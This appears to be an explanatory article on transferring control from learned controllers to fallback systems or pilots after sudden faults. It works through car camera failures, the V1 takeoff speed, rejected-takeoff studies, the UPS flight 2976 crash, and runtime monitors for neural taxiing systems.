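# Handover between learned controllers and fallback or human operators after sudden faults

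## Transferring control after a sudden fault: the basic problem

Handover is the transfer of control over a machine from one controller or person to another. Most handovers are routine, as when a pilot switches on the autopilot after takeoff, and how long they take matters little. But when an engine fails on the runway, a vehicle's camera fails at motorway speed, or the plasma in a fusion device becomes unstable, control may have to pass to another controller or person within seconds or milliseconds. Increasingly, the controller being replaced is a learned one.

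A learned controller gets some or all of its behaviour from training on data. For example, a neural network might take a camera image and return a steering command, with no hand-written rule for what a lane marking looks like. Robotics researchers now build much larger versions. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that connect images and written instructions directly to a robot's movements. A fallback controller is simpler or better verified, and takes over when the active controller is no longer reliable. It might only hold the lane and brake, which would make it perform poorly in ordinary traffic. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) says that fallbacks often give up performance for safety, and it counts takeover by a human expert as a fallback.

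A sudden fault is a failure that appears with little or no warning and shortens the time in which a safe outcome is still possible. A burst tyre is an example, whereas a tyre that loses pressure over a week is not. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally treats such an event as a jump between discrete modes of operation, distinct from the small sensor noise within any one mode. The jump may change how the vehicle moves, as when a tyre bursts, or what it can observe, as when a camera fails.

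Performance margin is spare capacity beyond what the planned response to a fault needs, such as extra runway, braking, thrust or altitude. A car that needs 33 m to stop and has 60 m of clear road has a margin of 27 m. The commit-or-abort threshold is the value of speed, distance, time or estimated risk at which the correct response changes between continuing and aborting. One example is the alert height used for automatic landing in fog. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), part of the European aviation regulator's certification rules, defines it for aircraft with redundant landing systems. If one of the required redundant systems fails above the alert height, the crew breaks off the approach and climbs away, unless they can continue under less demanding landing limits, but if it fails below that height, they ignore the failure and land. For landings in the lowest visibility,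 the alert height must be at least 30 m and should not normally be above 90 m.

### Four stages and a time budget

A handover after a fault has four stages: detection, decision, transfer and recovery. A monitor or a person detects a problem, then software or a person decides whether it warrants a change of control. During the transfer, the brakes, rudder or motors stop receiving commands from the old controller and start receiving them from the new one. Recovery is the manoeuvre that follows, and it lasts until the machine is out of danger. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, divides the process more finely, with separate steps for isolating a fault and estimating its size. Those steps matter for writing diagnostic software, but for timing they are part of detection and decision.

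The four stages together must not outlast the time that the situation allows. Engineers can often calculate the recovery in advance, so it is convenient to set that part aside first. What remains is the time budget: the time between the fault and the last moment at which the fallback can still succeed. The condition for a successful handover is then

detection time + decision time + transfer time ≤ time budget.

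Automotive engineers use a related quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) defines it as the shortest time from a fault to a possible failure if no protective mechanism acts. Within this interval, the system must detect the fault, react and reach a controlled state. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applies the same limit to the switching logic, which must select the right channel and finish the switch-over before the interval ends.

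Block diagrams tend to leave out these delays. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for instance, a detection function reports a fault in the primary module and control passes "immediately" to a verified fallback module. This describes the logic correctly, but a real system takes time to read its sensors, compute and move its actuators. Average figures for this time can mislead, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends examining the slowest responses and the missed deadlines over the whole path from sensor to actuator, because a numerically correct command can still be unsafe if it arrives too late.

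When control passes to a person, doubt about who is in charge can add to the delay. The *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* survey calls for an explicit record of when authority changed and whether the recipient took it. Without this record, each party may expect the other to act.

### An illustrative case: a car loses its camera

Suppose that a car's only forward camera fails. The last good images showed 60 m of clear road, and the car has no information about anything further ahead. The fallback brakes at a constant 6 m/s². From speed *v*, braking at a rate *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*. Whatever is left of the 60 m is available for detection, decision and transfer, and the car covers that distance at full speed, so

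time budget = (60 − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*.

| Speed | Braking distance | Road left over | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 52 m | 8 m | 0.3 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33 m | 27 m | 1.3 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 19 m | 41 m | 2.8 s |

Slowing by a fifth, from 25 to 20 m/s, makes the budget about four times as long. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so the slower car can travel farther before it must brake, and it also takes longer to cover each metre. The budget reaches zero at about 27 m/s. Above that speed, no fallback can stop the car within 60 m, however quickly it takes over.

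The consequences of missing the deadline differ just as much between the two speeds. If detection and switching take a full second, the car at 20 m/s stops with about 7 m to spare, while the car at 25 m/s reaches the end of its known road still travelling at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the time available for detection and switching at 20 m/s shrinks to half a second, and at 25 m/s the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes immediately.

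Software already running in parallel with the main controller might take over in 0.3 s, but a distracted person could not. Even 1.3 s would hardly help, because the person must look up, work out what has happened and find the brake pedal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly concludes that people respond too slowly for many collision and balance events in robots, and are better suited to decisions that leave them enough time.

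A car that has lost its camera also needs a path to follow while it brakes. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) describes one solution from a German research project. The normal driving system produces an emergency path with a maximum speed profile alongside its ordinary trajectory, and a separate function called Safe Halt takes that path as its input. The fallback can therefore use a path planned before the fault.

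On a real road, the clear distance changes constantly, and so does the time available to intervene. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes computing this time as the car drives and calls it the "last safe intervention time". The software takes the current trajectory, adds an escape manoeuvre that uses the vehicle's full permitted capacity, and checks how long the car could delay the escape before the predicted risk becomes unreasonable. If no escape removes that risk, the value is zero. The calculation relies on the vehicle's model of its surroundings, so an error in that model makes the deadline wrong.

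### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

In the camera example, the car can stop on an empty shoulder, where it is in little danger. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, so a person or a controller must keep flying it until it is on the ground. Among robots, a stationary arm can usually freeze safely, but a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot may do harm by stopping.

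Even a car is not always safe once it has stopped. Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. They point out that a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot continue, does not always meet this definition. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane just past a bend may still pose an unreasonable risk.

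The design a machine needs depends largely on whether it has a safe stopped state and how quickly it can reach it. After a fault, a fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a defined safe state. A fail-operational system keeps working at nominal performance. A fail-degraded system keeps working at reduced performance, like a combustion engine in limp-home mode. Stolte and colleagues proposed these definitions because they found the existing ones inconsistent. Several authors had used "fail-operational" for systems that maintain only a core function for long enough to reach a safe state.

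Their steering example shows that the terms depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Two electric motors turn the wheels, under purely electronic control. If one motor develops a fault and drops to zero torque, that motor is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Each label also applies only to a particular combination of faults, since a system that survives the loss of one motor may not survive the loss of both. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* explains that fail-operational behaviour is necessary wherever switching off does not immediately lead to a safe state. Steering therefore needs it even in a car that can park, because the car takes several seconds to stop and has to steer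 throughout.

Automatic landing systems follow a similar division. After a failure, a fail-passive system leaves the aircraft in trim and close to its path but does not complete the landing, so the pilot takes over. A fail-operational system completes the landing with its remaining parts, for example with two autopilots out of three. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) requires a fail-operational system to behave as a fail-passive one after a first failure that removes its redundancy, and requires the probability of its total loss below the alert height to be "extremely remote". This justifies ignoring a failure close to the ground, since the remaining equipment has to work only for a short descent and the ground roll.

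A fail-operational design can still fall short under some driving conditions. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes four classes of fallback for driverless vehicles, from seamless to absent. Each fallback is graded twice, once from its architecture and once from tests under specified conditions. A blocked shoulder or sun glare can make the tested class lower than the designed one. If the gap is one class, the developer must qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the vehicle drives. A gap of two or more invalidates the claim for those conditions. Each grade must come with the measured detection and initiation times, the time to reach the stopped state, the place where the vehicle stopped and a success rate with its confidence interval. The scheme is a proposal to standards bodies and leaves the pass marks open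 for each type of vehicle and level of acceptable risk, so two developers could grade the same fallback differently.

### Early alarms and late ones

A monitor can rarely be sure at the first sign of trouble that a fault is real. If the camera in the earlier example delivers 30 frames per second and one frame arrives blank, the cause may be a real failure or just a glitch. A monitor that triggers the fallback on a single blank frame will catch every real failure almost at once, but it will also make the car brake hard for every glitch. Waiting for ten blank frames would filter out the glitches but take a third of a second, which at 25 m/s is already more than the whole budget.

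Wherever engineers place the threshold, they face the same trade-off between false alarms and failed recoveries. An early threshold causes interventions that no fault required, while with a late one the system may identify the fault correctly but leave the fallback too little room to work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) makes the threshold explicit by declaring a perception fault when the error in the vehicle's estimate of its own state leaves a permitted range. A narrower range triggers the fallback more readily. An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, and people stop trusting a machine that keeps triggering its fallback needlessly. If engineers can quantify the harm from both kinds of error, they can choose the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

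Better detectors and a longer time budget both ease the trade-off. The Fallback-Safe method changes the normal plan only as much as needed to ensure that some fallback could still bring the system to a recoverable state within a fixed number of steps. In the camera example, this would mean slowing down before anything had failed.

Learned controllers make the threshold harder to set, in part because their errors are difficult to predict. A simple check can detect a broken wire because the signal disappears. But a neural network that receives an unfamiliar image keeps producing steering commands at the usual rate and in the usual format, and every component still works as designed. Gao and colleagues note that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes, and that the cause is harder to identify when these change together.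 Engineers cannot list the ways a large network fails as they can for a brake valve, so they cannot specify in advance every input that should trigger a handover.

An obvious remedy is to hand over control when the network's reported confidence drops. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the predictions reported at 95% are correct. Zheng and colleagues use 0.95 as an example of the level at which a planner might treat another driver's cut-in as settled and respond to it, if the confidence is calibrated. If only 80% of the predictions reported at 95% were correct, the planner would commit to the wrong response in one case out of five, four times as often as its designers intended. Such overconfidence delays the handover, and underconfidence adds false alarms. The software can also discard a good estimate, for instance when a perception module attaches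 a low confidence to an object's position but the planner receives only the position.

A separate fault detector helps if it fails independently of the controller. Shared training data, clocks or power supplies undermine that independence. The methods for checking such detectors are also weakest for unfamiliar inputs, where learned controllers most need them. In the literature that Zheng and colleagues reviewed, researchers typically use formal guarantees for physical hazards but rely heavily on tests for unfamiliar inputs, and a test set contains only the anomalies its makers thought to include.

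## The takeoff decision speed: stop or fly

An engine failure during takeoff is easier to plan for than an unfamiliar image given to a neural network. Engineers know how much thrust the failure removes and how well the aircraft brakes, so they can work out the correct response before the aircraft moves. The result is a single airspeed, V1, the highest at which the pilot must take the first action to stop and the lowest at which takeoff can continue after an engine failure. A human crew, not a learned controller, makes the decision, but few commit-or-abort thresholds have such a fully documented derivation.

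### What the certification rules assume

The calculation starts from VEF, which section 25.107 of the US airworthiness rules defines as the airspeed at which the critical engine is assumed to fail. The critical engine is the one whose loss affects the aircraft most. The manufacturer chooses VEF but may not set it below the minimum control speed on the ground, because at lower speeds the pilot cannot hold the aircraft straight against the uneven thrust.

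After an engine fails, the aircraft keeps gaining speed on its remaining engines while the pilot notices and reacts. V1 must be at least VEF plus this gain. The interval ends with the pilot's first action to stop the aircraft, such as applying the brakes, reducing thrust or raising the speed brakes on the wings. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, states that certification assumes a recognition time of one second. An aircraft that still accelerates at 0.9 m/s² after losing an engine gains only 0.9 m/s in that time, so VEF can lie just below V1.

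The accelerate-stop distance is the runway needed to accelerate to V1 and then brake to a stop. The FAA requires manufacturers, in section 25.109, to calculate it for a dry runway both with an engine failing at VEF and with all engines running, and to use the longer distance. The all-engines calculation matters because crews also reject takeoffs for burst tyres and other faults that leave the engines at full power. Both calculations assume that the pilot starts to reject the takeoff at V1, and add the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds at that speed. This extra distance increases the runway length the aircraft needs but does not change V1.

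Other parts of the rule are also cautious. Manufacturers must demonstrate the most demanding stop with brakes that have no more than 10% of their permitted wear left. On a dry runway they may not count reverse thrust, so a crew that uses it gets braking that the published distance doesn't include. On a wet runway they may count it if it works reliably and needs no exceptional skill. They must also reduce the assumed tyre grip to allow for the anti-skid system. Unless tests support another figure, they multiply the available friction by 0.80 for the most refined type of system and by 0.30 for a simple on-off one.

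If the takeoff continues with one engine failed, the aircraft must climb to a required height within the available takeoff distance. *High Time to Redefine V1* (Lacagnina, 2011) gives this height as 35 ft (10.7 m) above a dry runway and 15 ft (4.6 m) above a wet one. Manufacturers typically choose the V1 at which stopping and continuing need the same distance, called the balanced field length.

### A speed for acting, not for deciding

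Pilots and accident investigators often call V1 the "takeoff decision speed". This was once its official definition, but the FAA dropped it in the late 1990s because it suggested that the pilot decides at V1. The pilot must decide earlier, because the calculated stopping distance is valid only if the pilot is closing the throttles or pressing the brakes as the aircraft passes V1.

Lacagnina contrasts this with decision height, the height at which a pilot approaching in poor visibility must either see the runway or climb away. A pilot may decide exactly at that height, and the aircraft may sink slightly below it as the climb begins. Takeoff calculations include no similar allowance for deciding. Lacagnina found the old name in recent publications from the FAA and from accident investigators in several countries, and petitioned the FAA to adopt "takeoff action speed". He suspects the old name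 contributes to accidents but offers no data to test this.

The pilot who is not flying calls out V1 as the aircraft passes it. If the other pilot has not begun to stop by then, the takeoff continues unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly. Many airlines also have a lower threshold, usually 80 or 100 knots (41 or 51 m/s). Below it, crews reject the takeoff for any fault they notice. Between it and V1, they stop only for an engine failure or a problem that affects safe handling.

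A false alarm does more harm at higher speeds, so stopping requires stronger evidence as the aircraft accelerates. A minor warning can justify a stop at 40 knots, where stopping is harmless, but stopping for the same warning at 140 knots could cause an accident. Most modern aircraft therefore suppress many system warnings during takeoff, typically from 80 knots until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 ft.

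### An illustrative takeoff on a 2,400 m runway

Suppose that V1 is 70 m/s (136 knots), and that the aircraft accelerates at 1.8 m/s² and brakes at 3.0 m/s². With all engines running until the pilot acts,

stopping distance = 70²/(2 × 1.8) + 2 × 70 + 70²/(2 × 3.0) = 1,361 + 140 + 817 ≈ 2,320 m.

This leaves about 80 m of a 2,400 m runway. If the pilot first acts four seconds after V1, and the aircraft holds a constant 70 m/s until then, it covers 280 m before braking starts. Only 759 m of runway then remain for a stop that needs 817 m, so the aircraft leaves the end at about 19 m/s, or 67 km/h. The speed is this high even though the runway is only 58 m too short, because a braking aircraft loses more speed per metre as it slows.

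The longest delay that still keeps the aircraft on the runway is 3.2 seconds, again assuming constant speed. That assumption is optimistic, because an aircraft with a burst tyre and healthy engines continues to accelerate until the pilot closes the throttles. If it accelerated at the full 1.8 m/s² for four seconds, it would reach 77 m/s before braking and run off the end of the runway at about 39 m/s.

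A crew can also work backwards from V1 to find the last fault it can respond to by stopping. Suppose the pilots take three seconds from the fault to their first action. After a burst tyre, they act by V1 only if the fault occurred below about 65 m/s. For an engine failure that cuts acceleration to 0.9 m/s², the limit is about 67 m/s.

To calculate the distance needed to continue the takeoff, we assume that the aircraft lifts off at 76 m/s and covers another 400 m before reaching 35 ft, and we ignore the one second between VEF and V1. If an engine fails at 70 m/s, the aircraft needs 487 m to accelerate from there to lift-off, and reaches 35 ft about 2,250 m from where it started. It could therefore either stop or continue. The table gives the two speeds between which a usable V1 must lie, for this takeoff and several variations of it.

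| Situation | Lowest speed for continuing | Highest speed for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Original case, dry, 2,400 m | 66.0 m/s | 71.3 m/s |
| 3% heavier | 70.4 m/s | 70.6 m/s |
| 5% heavier | 73.1 m/s | 70.2 m/s |
| Wet runway, 35 ft required | 66.0 m/s | 65.6 m/s |
| Wet runway, 15 ft required | 61.7 m/s | 65.6 m/s |
| Dry runway of 2,700 m | 57.2 m/s | 75.7 m/s |

Extra weight mainly reduces the aircraft's ability to continue the takeoff. The heavier aircraft accelerates more slowly, must reach a higher speed to lift off and climbs less steeply. In the table, its assumed braking deceleration stays at 3.0 m/s² because tyre grip increases with the load on the wheels. With 3% more weight, the range of usable speeds shrinks to almost a single value, and with 5% more it disappears. If an engine failed between 70.2 and 73.1 m/s, the heavier aircraft could neither stop within the required distance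 nor reach 35 ft in time. The crew must leave some load behind or use a longer runway.

Water on the runway mainly affects stopping. If braking falls to 2.0 m/s², a stop from 70 m/s needs about 2,730 m, so V1 has to be lower. But an aircraft that lost an engine at the lower speed could not reach the required 35 ft in time. Reducing the requirement to 15 ft solves this. The table uses 250 m for the distance between lift-off and 15 ft, which lets V1 fall to between 62 and 65 m/s. The aircraft then has less clearance over obstacles if an engine fails.

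A longer runway widens the range in both directions. On a 2,700 m runway, an aircraft that kept V1 at 70 m/s could tolerate a delay of 7.5 seconds at constant speed, compared with 3.2 seconds on the original runway. If the airline used the extra length to carry more cargo, it would lose much of this margin. Whatever the runway length, V1 may not exceed the rotation speed, VR, at which the pilot raises the nose to lift off.

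### Why crews reject too late

Rejected takeoffs are rare. Van Es puts the rate at about one in 1,800 takeoffs, so a long-haul pilot might experience one in 25 years. Almost 90% of rejected takeoffs happen below 100 knots, where stopping is easy. To find out what goes wrong at high speed, he collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 involving commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5,500 kg.

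Van Es selected 135 accidents and serious incidents in which the crew began to stop after V1. The sample therefore cannot show how often crews reject a takeoff above V1, or how often they do so without harm, because it excludes uneventful stops. It also excludes crews that wrongly continued. In 90% of the selected cases, the aircraft failed to stop on the runway.

Van Es compared rejected takeoffs before and after 1993, when a Boeing-led industry group published training material on them. The reasons for stopping hardly changed. Causes other than the engines led to about 77% of the rejections before the material was published and 82% after. These causes included tyre failures, wrong flap settings, bird strikes, vibration and poor coordination between the pilots. Engine trouble was still the largest single category.

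Van Es suggests that pilots find engine failures easier to judge than other faults because they can read the instruments, compare the speed with V1 and apply a rule. No equivalent rule covers a loud bang or violent vibration, and certification offers little guidance on which combinations of symptoms make an aircraft unsafe to fly. Simulator training has also concentrated on engine failures, leaving crews less prepared for other faults.

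He also judged whether each crew should have stopped.

| Was rejecting correct? | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| No | 50.8% | 44.4% |
| Unknown | 15.9% | 23.6% |

These percentages fit samples of 63 and 72 cases, which would mean 32 wrong decisions in each period. A difference of six percentage points in samples this small is weak evidence that the training improved decisions. The rate of such accidents and serious incidents per takeoff fell by about 25%, but van Es could not attribute this to the training, because engines, tyres and maintenance had also improved. He also judged the decisions with hindsight, and most of the pilots believed at the time that they were choosing correctly.

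In two events at Frankfurt, captains misread the evidence and rejected the takeoff. In March 1993, the captain of a Boeing 747 saw a pair of buzzards over the runway, then heard a bang and felt the aircraft swing left. He concluded that the birds had damaged two engines, so he rejected the takeoff at 177 knots, above V1. A bird had entered only one engine. The aircraft could not stop in the remaining distance, and the pilot steered it onto soft ground to avoid the landing-system equipment beyond the runway. In the other event, a burst tyre shook the aircraft so violently that the captain thought it could not fly. He stopped on the runway, but van Es says he should have continued the takeoff.

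About a third of the crews were nevertheless right to stop after V1. The rule allows crews to stop after V1 if the aircraft cannot fly, for example because several engines have failed or because the load is so far forward that the pilot cannot raise the nose. In these cases even running off the end of the runway is better than continuing, so a crew that always continued after V1 could make a fatal mistake.

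In 11% of the later cases and 17% of the earlier ones, the crew decided before V1 but did not act until after it. A 1970 Qantas simulator study shows how this can happen. The pilots did not know that an engine would fail just before V1. In 14% of the trials, more than two seconds passed between the failure and the first call. The reaction to the call took more than two seconds in 35% of trials, and more than four seconds in 17%.

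A later simulator study at Cranfield measured how quickly airline pilots responded to a call to abort. Their responses became faster as speed increased, but slower again close to V1. The decision may be hardest there because the two options are most evenly matched. Van Es also lists the delays between recognition and action in five real accidents, which ranged from 0.8 to 4 seconds. Two of the five crews took 4 seconds. In the earlier example, that delay would be enough to run off the 2,400 m runway if recognition came at V1.

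At many airlines only the captain may reject a takeoff, so if the first officer is flying, the captain must take control during the emergency. A 1992 Boeing simulator study found that the least runway remained when the first officer both called and carried out the stop, even though this required no handover. That result rested on only six trials, with an experienced Boeing captain playing the first officer. Boeing then tested a large group of pilots from one airline, including real first officers, and gained more confidence in its advice that the captain should both call and carry out the stop. Many operating manuals now include this advice.

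### Letting the aircraft reject the takeoff

A computer that monitors thrust could respond to an engine failure in a fraction of a second. Inventors have patented an automatic rejected takeoff system that relies on this quick response. The system may stop the aircraft from speeds up to a limit above V1, and because the aircraft travels less far before the system reacts, a heavier aircraft can use the same runway.

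In the earlier example, if an automatic system needed an allowance of only 0.2 seconds instead of the two seconds at V1, the highest speed for stopping would rise from 71.3 to 73.3 m/s. Alternatively, the airline could carry more weight. The greatest weight with a usable threshold would rise from about 3% to about 4.4% above the original, or roughly one extra tonne for an 80-tonne aircraft. This weight gain is small because the heavier aircraft must still be able to continue on its remaining engines.

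The computer and the pilot would then have different thresholds. At the original weight, the computer could still stop the aircraft at 72 m/s, but a pilot with the normal allowance could not and would have to continue. At the increased weight, between about 70 and 72 m/s, a manual stop would need too much runway and a continued takeoff would not reach 35 ft in time. An airline that used the gain to carry more cargo would therefore depend on the automatic system working whenever an engine failed in that speed range.

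The NLR figures suggest that a system measuring only thrust would miss most of the faults that led crews to reject above V1. If it also responded to vibration or noise, it would rely on the same ambiguous evidence that misled the captains at Frankfurt. A false alarm near the limit speed would cause a maximum-effort stop with almost no runway to spare.

No certified airliner appears to reject takeoffs automatically. Many have an automatic braking mode that applies full braking in a rejected takeoff, but only after the pilot decides to stop and closes the throttles. The certification rules also define V1 by the pilot's first action to stop, so a manufacturer that wanted credit for a computer's faster reaction would probably have to agree on a different basis with the regulator.

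### UPS flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, UPS flight 2976, a three-engined MD-11F freighter, took off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the left engine and its pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing, separated shortly after the pilot raised the nose. Fire broke out where the pylon had been and burned until impact. The aircraft cleared the fence beyond the runway, struck a warehouse roof and crashed among industrial buildings.

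The crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground. Some accounts still give 14 deaths rather than 15 because one of the injured died 51 days later, according to a footnote in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*.

The crew had passed V1 before the engine came off. A copy of the cockpit transcript in AvBrief's *NTSB Releases Video of UPS MD-11 Engine Separation* shows the V1 call at 17:12:58 and the call to rotate at 17:13:02. A low thump follows at 17:13:09, and two seconds later one of the pilots asks what the problem is. Under the V1 rule, a crew in this position continues the takeoff.

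The aircraft could hardly have stopped anyway. Its groundspeed was about 184 knots (95 m/s), and its nose was already up. Searchers found the engine about 8,700 ft along the 11,877 ft runway, according to FLYING's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing*, which leaves about 970 m of runway. The engine tumbled after it separated, so its position is only a rough guide to where the failure happened. Stopping within 970 m would have required braking at about 4.6 m/s² with no delay, about 50% harder than in the illustrative case.

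Continuing the takeoff failed as well. The aircraft climbed no higher than about 30 ft by its radio altimeter, less than the 35 ft the rules require after losing an engine. The pilots increased thrust on the two remaining engines, but the groundspeed stayed at about 184 knots until the last seconds. V1 is calculated for an aircraft that has lost one engine's thrust but is otherwise intact. This aircraft had lost the engine itself and its pylon, its wing was burning, and the recorder showed small disturbances in the speed of the tail engine. In its January 2026 update, the NTSB was still studying why the aircraft did not climb, so how much each kind of damage contributed remains unknown.

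An engine that separates can also damage the wing, as an earlier accident shows. In 1979, American Airlines flight 191, a DC-10, lost its left engine, the pylon and about 3 ft of the wing's leading edge during rotation at Chicago. It climbed to about 325 ft, rolled left and crashed, killing 273 people. Damage to the hydraulic system had let the slats retract. Slats are movable surfaces on the front of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The MD-11 was developed from the DC-10, but Boeing testified that the slats on the UPS aircraft stayed extended (Z93 Country, 2026), so the same explanation probably does not apply to the Louisville accident.

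The failure began in a bearing in the rear pylon mount. NTSB investigators found that fatigue cracks had started around the whole circumference of the bearing's outer ring, and that fatigue cracking covered about 75% of the fracture surface. In 2011, Boeing told operators about four earlier failures of such rings but judged that such failures would not endanger a flight. At a hearing in May 2026, NTSB staff described ten earlier cases from nine operator reports, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. After the crash, inspectors found displaced rings on three other UPS MD-11s and one DC-10.

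Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reports that UPS cited Boeing's assessment to explain why it had not required more detailed inspections, and that Boeing has acknowledged misjudging the risk. The takeoff rule also depended on that assessment, because no choice of V1 can protect an aircraft that can neither stop nor climb. A crew can rely on V1 for an engine failure only if engineers have made structural failures of this kind extremely unlikely.

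The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but at the end of the May hearing it hoped to have answers by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026).

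## A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and the verified controller behind it

Engineers can calculate how close to danger a machine can get before its fallback controller could no longer save it. They can then design the system to switch to the fallback just before that point, whatever has gone wrong with the neural network controlling the machine. This is useful because they cannot predict a network's failures the way they can predict the effect of losing an engine on takeoff. Several research groups have tried this method on taxiing aircraft, which move slowly and can usually stop.

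The network takes an image from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the centreline and the direction the aircraft points. A simple steering rule then turns the nose wheel to reduce both errors. Only the network is trained, but the two together count as a learned controller because the steering depends entirely on the network's estimates.

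Without a fallback, such a network can perform badly. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes more than 4,000 simulated runs with TaxiNet, a taxiing network from Boeing. Each run started at a random point up to 8 m from the centreline, with the aircraft pointing up to 30° away from the line's direction, between 6 am and 6 pm, with or without rain. The aircraft met the researchers' tracking requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Few aircraft start taxiing 8 m off the centreline and 30° off its direction, so these figures probably overstate the failure rate in routine use, but even a small fraction of that rate would be unacceptable on a real runway.

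### Four monitors and three commands

Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, developers must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They cannot show this for a neural network, because nothing in its source code corresponds to a particular requirement (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). The usual measure of test coverage does not help either, because tests can easily exercise 100% of a network's code and still miss unintended behaviour (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

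His team at Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, used run-time assurance, which monitors an unverified controller during operation and replaces its commands when they threaten safety. Collins built the demonstration with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the work.

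Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network. The first adds up the aircraft's sideways movement from its GPS velocity. The second finds the painted centreline in a camera image with conventional edge and pattern detection. The third uses accelerations from the inertial sensors. The system uses the GPS monitor by default, switches to the vision monitor if GPS is missing or less accurate, and uses the inertial monitor only when neither is available.

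The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration shifts the estimated position by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 m after a minute. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity shifts it by 3 m after a minute.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. The system uses this check to decide when it can end an intervention.

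The monitors' estimates lead to one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This reduces unnecessary stops, which are hazardous because they leave the aircraft standing on the runway. The software predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if halted, and halts it before that point leaves the pavement.

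The team tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and then steered at 4 pm, while another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. In the demonstrations, the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft before it left the runway. These tests show that the system can work, but Cofer does not report the number of runs or the rate of unnecessary stops, so they do not show how often it works.

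The monitors also depend on each other. The vision monitor resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two, so if worn paint or a tar seam causes an error in the vision monitor's estimate, that error can carry over into the others.

### Simulated tests with a fallback

Two academic groups have published figures for simpler fallbacks. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, the simulated aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centreline, and the fallback braked it to a stop. The camera images began to deteriorate, for example through darkness, between 13 and 19 seconds into the run and got steadily worse over the next five seconds. The researchers used 100 runs to set the monitor's threshold and another 900 to test it.

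False alarms were close to zero, even when the researchers set the tolerated risk of missing a fault as low as 5%. Over 80% of the runs in which the fallback stepped in would have failed without it. In the others, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway, although the images had presumably deteriorated in most of them. A monitor can therefore detect a real fault and still stop the aircraft unnecessarily. The test runs contained only the kinds of image fault used for calibration.

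The fallback in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* reduces the aircraft's speed a little each time a detector flags an image. The network takes over again at the first safe image, but if the flagged images continue, the aircraft eventually stops. In two simulated examples, the aircraft left the runway under the network alone and stayed on it with the fallback. The added checks slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles per second, so at 5 m/s the aircraft travels about 5 cm farther in each cycle. The fallback also needs a rough measurement of position and heading from a source other than the suspect image.

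### NASA's analysis of a centreline-tracking system

NASA researchers He, Schumann and Yu studied a similar system in more detail to find out where it fails and turn those findings into rules for a monitor. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* describes their feed-forward network, which estimates cross-track and heading error from each image alone. They simulated the aircraft taxiing down the runway from many starting positions and headings, and counted a run as successful if the cross-track error stayed below a limit. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 ft (9 m). About half succeeded with a limit of 40 ft (12 m), and aircraft that started left of the centreline did better than those that started right of it.

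With the 40 ft limit, the system performed satisfactorily only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Images taken earlier were darker than the training images, and by 3 pm the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway in front of the camera.

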